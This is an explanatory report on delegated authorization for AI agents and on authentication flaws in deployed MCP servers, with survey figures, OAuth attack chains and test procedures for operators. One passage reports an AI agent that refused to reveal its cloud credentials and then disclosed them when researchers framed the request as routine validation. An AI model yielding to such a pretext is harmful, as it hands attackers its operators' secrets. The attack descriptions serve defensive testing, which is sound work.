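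- A delegation token, which refers to the other two and contains the agent's limits and an expiry time. Ana signs it herself, so she would need a signing key, which an ordinary OAuth login doesn't require.

Agents could also use these tokens to check each other. In the paper's example, a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer's agent. Without such a check, an impostor could submit false claims in the hospital's name.

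South and colleagues recommend limiting the files and tools an agent can reach, rather than relying on a description of its task. Ordinary software can enforce a list of permitted files even when the model has been misled. A user could still write the limits in plain language, have a model translate them into formal rules, and then review the rules. The researchers leave the reliability of this translation to future work.

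Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) applies the idea to longer chains, using Biscuit. The first block of the token sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of further steps. Each agent that passes on the job adds a signed block containing the next agent's name, its narrower permissions and the reason for involving it. In one example, an orchestrating agent may use every tool and spend up to 5 dollars. It lets a research agent search, browse and spend up to 50 cents, and the research agent lets a temporary helper search and spend up to 10 cents. The last agent sends the whole token in an extra header with its MCP call, so the server can check every step.

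The checks take very little time. On one computer, AIP's simpler, single-step format raised the average time of an MCP call from 0.30 to 0.52 milliseconds. In ten runs where one Gemini 2.5 Flash agent passed a job to another, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2,749, or 0.086%.

Prakash also ran six types of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six types. The other two broke rules that ordinary tokens don't have, by exceeding the maximum number of steps or leaving out the reason for a step. The test therefore shows that the software enforces AIP's own rules, and repeating each attack 100 times adds little. Prakash didn't compare AIP with a real OAuth 2.1 system or deploy it with real users. AIP also can't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately received, and an agent can lie about its results in the optional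 final block.

### Permissions that an agent picks up on the way

The subset rule covers the permissions that Ana passes down, but an agent can also get new ones from outside services by opening an account, renting a machine or signing up another agent. Zhu and Wang, whose prototype holds back such acquisitions until it has determined what access they give, describe two ways around a simple spending limit:

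- An agent may have only one helper at a time. It signs up four free helpers under different names, and the spending limit has no effect because they cost nothing.
- An agent buys a credential and gets a refund. The money is available again, but the credential still works, so the agent can buy another.

Their prototype therefore counts everything an agent and its helpers currently hold, regardless of what it cost or what names they used. They tested it with the MCP client components of two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, in 18 cases that involved starting a container (an isolated environment for running a program). Both harmless cases succeeded, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorized start.

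These tests ran locally and used prepared calls instead of letting a model choose tools. The design also works only if every acquisition passes through the checking program. A cloud service that shows a new key directly to the agent bypasses that check.

### Are the existing standards enough?

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that many new proposals for agents reinvent existing mechanisms. Its six authors work at companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, and several of these companies sell identity products. The paper treats an agent as an ordinary program that needs an identity. In an OAuth token, `client_id` can identify the agent and `sub` the user. For a service at another company, the paper recommends a signed statement like the one in Enterprise-Managed Authorization.

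Transaction tokens are recommended for work inside one service. Each token is valid for a single transaction with fixed details, so a thief who finds one in a log can't use it to start another payment or change the amount.

Investigators rely on logs to reconstruct a chain. Every entry must include the agent, the user, the resource, the action, the decision and a number that links related entries. An investigator can then follow a request from Ana's assistant to the summariser and on to the document server.

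Prakash replies that OAuth doesn't let an agent narrow its own token, and that a company can't check another's tokens unless the two have arranged this beforehand. A token from an exchange can record the earlier chain in nested `act` fields, although Prakash writes that it contains no such record. However, under the token exchange standard, the earlier agents are listed only for information, and a server may consider only the current agent when it decides on access. The nested fields also don't record the limits at each step. Linked logs can fill these gaps only after the event, and only if every company in the chain shares its logs.

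The existing standards are enough for Ana's company because it runs the summariser, the document server and the authorization server. It can use token exchange, record every agent and check the file path at the document server. South reaches a similar conclusion about agents that work within one organisation while the user is present. The case for a format like AIP is stronger when agents from several companies call each other without a shared authorization server. Even Prakash considers OAuth simpler and more mature for a single client calling a single server.

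Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge some gaps in the existing standards. For example, asking the user for confirmation mid-task may need further work. They also leave open how to turn a request in ordinary language into a list of permissions.

### Standards and products

WIMSE, the IETF's working group on identities for programs, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and in September 2026 a working-group version, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, replaced it. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, which can still change a great deal before it becomes a standard.

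The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), raises basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project's page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and leaves open whether the project will produce a working demonstration. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), published on 27 October, sets out NIST's design principles for such systems.

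Companies can already buy identity systems for agents. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* (2026) lists 16 tools. One of them, Aembit, gives an employee's personal agent its own identity, tied to the employee, and lets the company revoke that identity separately. BeyondTrust's product distinguishes an agent's actions from the user's and applies policies to MCP connections. Nvidia has added controls for agents' identity and delegated authority to its safety platform (Jadhav, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, 2026). South warned in 2025 that vendors were building separate systems that work poorly together.

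It is unclear whether any of these products can pass a user's permissions through several agents to an MCP server in a standard format. MCP products use some of the standards Kasselman and colleagues recommend, such as metadata documents and ID-JAGs, but these standards connect one client to one server. AIP has working code for MCP and is part of JamJet, which runs agents and also hosts Prakash's other protocols.

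## How well do deployed MCP servers follow these rules?

Many MCP servers on the public internet require no login. In a May 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 working remote servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone who connected, 2,312 (29%) used API keys or other static tokens, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

The researchers searched for typical MCP text, such as `tools/list`, on FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines instead of web pages. This returned 28,715 candidate addresses. A program then sent each address the opening message of an MCP connection and kept those that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of the results by hand and found that 99 were MCP servers.

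Search engines of this kind can miss servers behind firewalls. They also get less information to identify a server by if it refuses every request without a token, which probably makes open servers look more common than they are.

Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) points out that an open server doesn't break the protocol's rules, because authorization is optional. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which its owner had put online without a login by mistake. Anyone could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

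### From 2,428 OAuth servers to 119

To test complete logins, the researchers needed servers where their client could register itself. They therefore kept only those that advertised dynamic registration, and then removed every server on which they couldn't finish a normal login:

| Reason for removal | Servers removed | Servers left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (All OAuth servers) | – | 2,428 |
| No advertised dynamic registration | 1,310 | 1,118 |
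| Duplicate of another server | 387 | 731 |
| No login needed after all | 32 | 699 |
| Company access controls | 316 | 383 |
| Connection or other failure | 207 | 176 |
| Advertised registration address didn't exist | 50 | 126 |
| Sent a reply to the client before the user did anything | 7 | 119 |

The first count, of 7,973 servers, probably also includes many copies. More than a third of the 1,118 servers were copies of others, and for the first count the researchers had removed only repeated combinations of network address and port. A company that runs one open server at 20 addresses would therefore count 20 times.

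### The nine flaws

Zhou and colleagues connected the Copilot assistant in VS Code to each server and recorded the traffic. Some flaws are visible in a normal login, such as a missing PKCE challenge. To find others, their program changed a request and checked whether the server still accepted it. People inspected the consent pages and confirmed every flaw by hand. The program raised 379 alerts, of which 325 were correct, and the researchers found one flaw it had missed.

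| Flaw | What happened | Servers, out of 119 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open registration | Anyone could register any callback address | 114 (95.8%) |
| PKCE not enforced | The server accepted a login without PKCE, or with the `plain` method | 81 (68.1%) |
| Incomplete consent page | The page didn't show the callback address | 72 (60.5%) |
| Loose callback check | The server accepted a callback address that differed from the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
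| Unregistered client | The server accepted a client ID that nobody had registered | 12 (10.1%) |
| No PKCE upstream | The client's login used PKCE, but the server's login to another service didn't | 12 (10.1%) |
| Altered return address | The server trusted a changed address inside `state` | 7 (5.9%) |
| Reusable code | An authorization code worked more than once | 6 (5.0%) |
| Weak `state` | The value was missing, fixed or predictable | 3 (2.5%) |

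These counts add up to 335, ten more than the reported total, so at least one figure must be slightly wrong. The difference is too small to matter much.

All 119 servers had at least one flaw. The flaws fall into four groups: registration, upstream logins, clients that can't store a secret securely, and general OAuth mistakes. Thirty-nine servers had flaws from at least three of these groups.

### How the flaws combine

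A loose callback check can let an attacker steal an authorization code, but PKCE should still stop them from using it. One server that Zhou and colleagues describe neither checked callback addresses strictly nor required PKCE. It let AI tools create, change and delete documents and projects in a customer's workspace. An attacker could take a genuine login link, replace the callback address with their own and delete the PKCE challenge. If a customer followed the link and approved the login, the server would send the code to the attacker, who could exchange it without a verifier and take over the account.

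Another case required only that registration be open on a server that gave coding assistants access to error reports from a company's applications. The third case was the server for database projects that accepted an altered return address.

The researchers stopped before taking over anyone's account. They confirmed each flaw with their own accounts and tried the full attacks only in controlled environments.

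They reported the flaws to the affected companies and obtained nine CVE numbers, which the security industry uses to catalogue flaws. Seven, CVE-2026-26384 to CVE-2026-26390, are for open registration. CVE-2025-69898 is for the workspace server, and CVE-2025-61510 is for the open customer database, which wasn't one of the 119 servers.

### What "every server" means here

The result doesn't describe all OAuth servers. The 119 tested are about 5% of the 2,428, and the researchers selected them because they advertised dynamic registration, which turned out to be the most common source of flaws. The 1,310 servers that didn't advertise it probably didn't have those flaws, though they may have had others. The researchers also had to leave out 316 servers behind company access controls, more than twice as many as they tested. The operators of those 316 had at least restricted who could log in, so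 they may have been more careful about other things too.

The paper presents the fact that all 1,118 servers offered dynamic registration as a sign that developers choose it by default, but the group included only servers that offered it. Among all the OAuth servers, 46% offered it.

The flaws also differ greatly in seriousness. Restricting callback addresses at registration was only a recommendation, though Zhou and colleagues say the protocol should require it. A server with open registration therefore exposed its users to a real attack but did not necessarily break a rule. The PKCE result is stronger evidence of poor compliance, because OAuth 2.1 requires authorization servers to enforce PKCE in nearly all cases. Even excluding the registration flaws, at least 102 of the 119 servers (85.7%) failed to enforce PKCE or had an incomplete consent page.

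Ordinary OAuth services have similar problems. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 100 providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed. The study's testers could bypass PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it. The figure for MCP servers was higher, at 68.1%, but the two groups differ too much for a close comparison.

### Where the 8.5% figure comes from

A much lower figure for OAuth, 8.5% of servers, often appears in articles about MCP security. It comes from the survey that Skverer published for the security company Astrix in October 2025. He collected the README files of 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to identify the credentials that each server used. For 26.4% of the servers, the model found a mention of credentials but couldn't identify the type. Among the servers whose credential type it identified, OAuth's share is about 14%.

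The survey also measured a different connection. Skverer examined how MCP servers log in to the services behind them, such as GitHub, whereas Zhou and colleagues examined how clients log in to MCP servers. He found some of the repositories by searching for Claude Desktop's configuration file. Claude Desktop typically starts local servers, which don't use MCP's OAuth login. The two results therefore don't show that OAuth use rose from 8.5% to 30.45% in seven months.

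### Why counts of open servers differ

Several security companies have searched specifically for open servers. TrendAI's *MCP Security* reported 492 servers without a login or encryption in July 2025. TrendAI's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* raised the number to 1,467. Saleme (2026), in *May 2026*, dates that update to 28 April 2026. The total number of MCP servers probably also grew a lot in those nine months, so the increase doesn't show that operators became more careless.

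Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports a far higher number for the same day, 12,520 services. Censys, which scans the internet itself, had been looking for them for only four days. By 6 May it had found more than 21,000, presumably because its scanner was still catching up. Censys counts services rather than operators. A single network address hosted 177 services, and 42.6% of services offered exactly the same tools as at least one other.

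None of these numbers measures the share of all servers that are open, because a search for open servers leaves out most of those with a login. A 2025 search by the security company Knostic has the same limitation. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Deficit*, Knostic found 1,862 exposed servers and checked 119 by hand, all of which listed their tools to anyone. These are not the 119 servers in the Fudan study. SiliconANGLE (2025) describes a scan by another company, Bitsight, which also looked for servers that accepted connections without authentication.

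*MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) gives the most recent count, using data from AllMCPs, a directory that regularly contacts the servers it lists. On 30 November 2026, 4,664 of 8,774 hosted servers (53%) returned their tool list without a login. OAuth protected 34% and API keys 6%. Among servers with an "official" or owner-verified badge, 44% used OAuth.

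The rise from 40.55% to 53% doesn't mean security got worse after May. People submit a server to a public directory because they want strangers to use it, and some of these servers don't need a login. A company has little reason to list a private server that it protects with a key, which may be why static keys account for 29% of servers in the Fudan study but only 6% in the directory.

A server that lists its tools may still refuse to run them. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* examined servers that organisations had left exposed to the internet. About 70% listed their tools to an anonymous caller, but only about 42% returned real data in response to a tool call. The 53% in Aleinikov's data measures only listing, so the share of servers that strangers can use is probably lower.

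| Source | Date | Which servers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skverer | October 2025 | Repositories on GitHub | 8.5% used OAuth for upstream services |
| TrendAI | July 2025 | Servers without a login or encryption | 492 |
| TrendAI | April 2026 | Exposed servers | 1,467 |
| Censys | April 2026 | Services that answered its scanner | 12,520 |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 servers from two search engines | 40.55% had no login |
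| Wiz | 2026 | Servers that organisations had exposed | About 70% listed tools, and about 42% returned data |
| Aleinikov | November 2026 | 8,774 servers in a public directory | 53% listed tools without a login |

The Fudan and AllMCPs figures are the most useful for assessing the protocol's remote login, and both show that roughly a third of servers use OAuth.

Aleinikov's data don't show whether those logins work properly, and neither do the other measurements since July 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, reports that the company OX Security found security shortcomings in an analysis of more than 15,000 servers. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, shows that automatic risk scores are hard to interpret. His own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band, while a July study from the same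 year found that existing scanners rated 96.89% as risky. In that study's manual check of a sample of the alerts, fewer than half were correct.

### What the open servers expose

Tool names can be misleading. Censys found about 90 servers with tools called `run_command` or similar, but it didn't call the tools, so some may do nothing. One server appeared to publish a company's production passwords and API keys, but Censys thinks it was a trap for attackers or a test. Bloomberry (2026) found tools such as `create_transfer` and `get_resumes` on open company servers. A call to one financial company's server returned what looked like account data but may have been test data.

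Wiz did call some tools, and found real data on servers, some of them run by Fortune 500 companies. One server returned a named person's retirement account balance. Another gave access to an issue tracker containing security cases and hard-coded credentials. On a third, the tool was an AI agent with command-line access. It refused to show its cloud credentials at first, but revealed them when the researchers described the request as routine validation.

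Other people are looking for such servers too. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors suspicious internet traffic, describes a scanner that sends a correct MCP opening message and waits for a reply. The owner of one of these servers may not notice an intruder, because the server makes every request to the service behind it with its usual credential, so the intruder's requests look normal.

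### Did the rules change too fast?

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, argues that older servers may not have kept up with the specification:

| Revision | Main changes to the login rules | Dynamic registration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 November 2024 | No login rules | – |
| 26 March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1, with PKCE | Recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | Metadata for finding the login service, the `resource` parameter and mandatory audience checks | Recommended |
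| 25 November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents and step-up authorization | Optional |
| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check `iss` and tie their credentials to one authorization server | Deprecated |

Zhou and colleagues also blame the speed of change. They think many developers built just enough of the login for clients to connect and left out the security checks.

Recent revisions explain some of the study's findings better than others. No revision has required a login, so the 3,233 open servers weren't behind on any rule. Developers who got PKCE or single-use authorization codes wrong can't blame a recent revision either. PKCE had been part of MCP for more than a year when the study appeared, and an OAuth standard since 2015. OAuth required single-use codes long before MCP existed.

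The consent page is a better example, because the researchers take their advice on `localhost` warnings from the November 2025 revision, which was only about six months old. The changes also matter for dynamic registration, which the protocol recommended for eight months before favouring metadata documents. But a server that accepted any callback address was open to attack from its first day, so the original recommendation did more harm here than the later change.

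Evidence on how many servers run old software is mixed. Wiz reports that nearly all the exposed servers it found still used the November 2024 version of MCP, while Censys reports the March 2025 version for 89.4%. The scanners may have caused this disagreement. Under both versions, a client named a version in its opening message, and a server that supported it had to reply with the same one. Censys's scanner probably requested the March 2025 version, since Censys calls it the latest even though two newer ones were already out. A modern server could then have given the same reply as an old one.

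The transport is a clearer sign of a server's age. Of the 1,467 exposed servers in TrendAI's update, 1,227 used a transport that the protocol had deprecated long before. Many operators evidently install a server and never update it, so their servers would be out of date even if the rules had changed only once.

Many developers also don't use the protection they already have. TrendAI found that very few of the published FastMCP servers it examined used the framework's own authentication. Optional logins and unsafe defaults therefore seem to explain more of the flaws than the pace of the revisions does. Zhou and colleagues don't compare the flaws of older and newer servers, which would test this directly.

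The July revision could make it harder for servers to keep up. Model Context Protocol (2026) calls it the largest revision since launch. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) expects most servers that only look things up to need modest updates, but advises operators of remote HTTP servers to plan a broader review. The changelog classes the new authorization rules as minor changes, but noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* warns that they are more significant for anyone with a server on the internet.

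### Checks an operator can run

An operator can repeat the Fudan tests on a test copy of their own server, using their own accounts. The first check is for a missing login. The operator sends a request without a token (some required metadata is left out here):

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: docs.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/list

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list"}
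```

A server that requires a login should return a 401 error to a request sent without credentials. If the operator has deliberately made the tool list public, they should instead send a `tools/call` request for a harmless read-only tool, also without credentials. That call must fail unless the data is public too.

The next check covers open registration, the most common flaw in the study. The operator tries to register a website that has no connection with any approved client:

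```
POST /register HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Content-Type: application/json

{"client_name": "Registration test",
 "redirect_uris": ["https://unknown.example/callback"],
 "application_type": "web",
 "token_endpoint_auth_method": "none"}
```

If the reply contains a client ID, a stranger could register a client too. The operator should restrict the permitted callback addresses, or switch to metadata documents and turn off dynamic registration. They should also delete the test registration.

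For most of the remaining checks, the operator starts a normal login, copies the address from the browser and changes one thing at a time:

| Flaw | Test | Safe result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PKCE not enforced | Delete `code_challenge` and `code_challenge_method`. In a separate login, change `S256` to `plain`. | The server refuses both logins |
| Incomplete consent page | Read the page before approving | It shows where the browser will send the code |
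| Loose callback check | Change the domain in `redirect_uri`. Then restore it and add a path that doesn't exist. | The server refuses both addresses |
| Unregistered client | Replace `client_id` with an invented value | The server refuses the login |
| No PKCE upstream | Look at the address of the second login page, if there is one | It contains `code_challenge` and `S256` |
| Altered return address | Decode `state` in that address. If it contains a callback address, change it and finish the login. | The value is random, or the server rejects the change |
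| Reusable code | Exchange the same authorization code twice | The second attempt fails |
| Weak `state` | Compare the value in several logins | It is long, random and different each time |

The tests for loose callback checks and unregistered clients can produce false alarms, because some servers redirect the browser several times before they refuse a request. Zhou and colleagues' program stopped after five redirects, which caused 43 of its 54 false alarms. An operator should therefore follow the login to its end before recording a failure.
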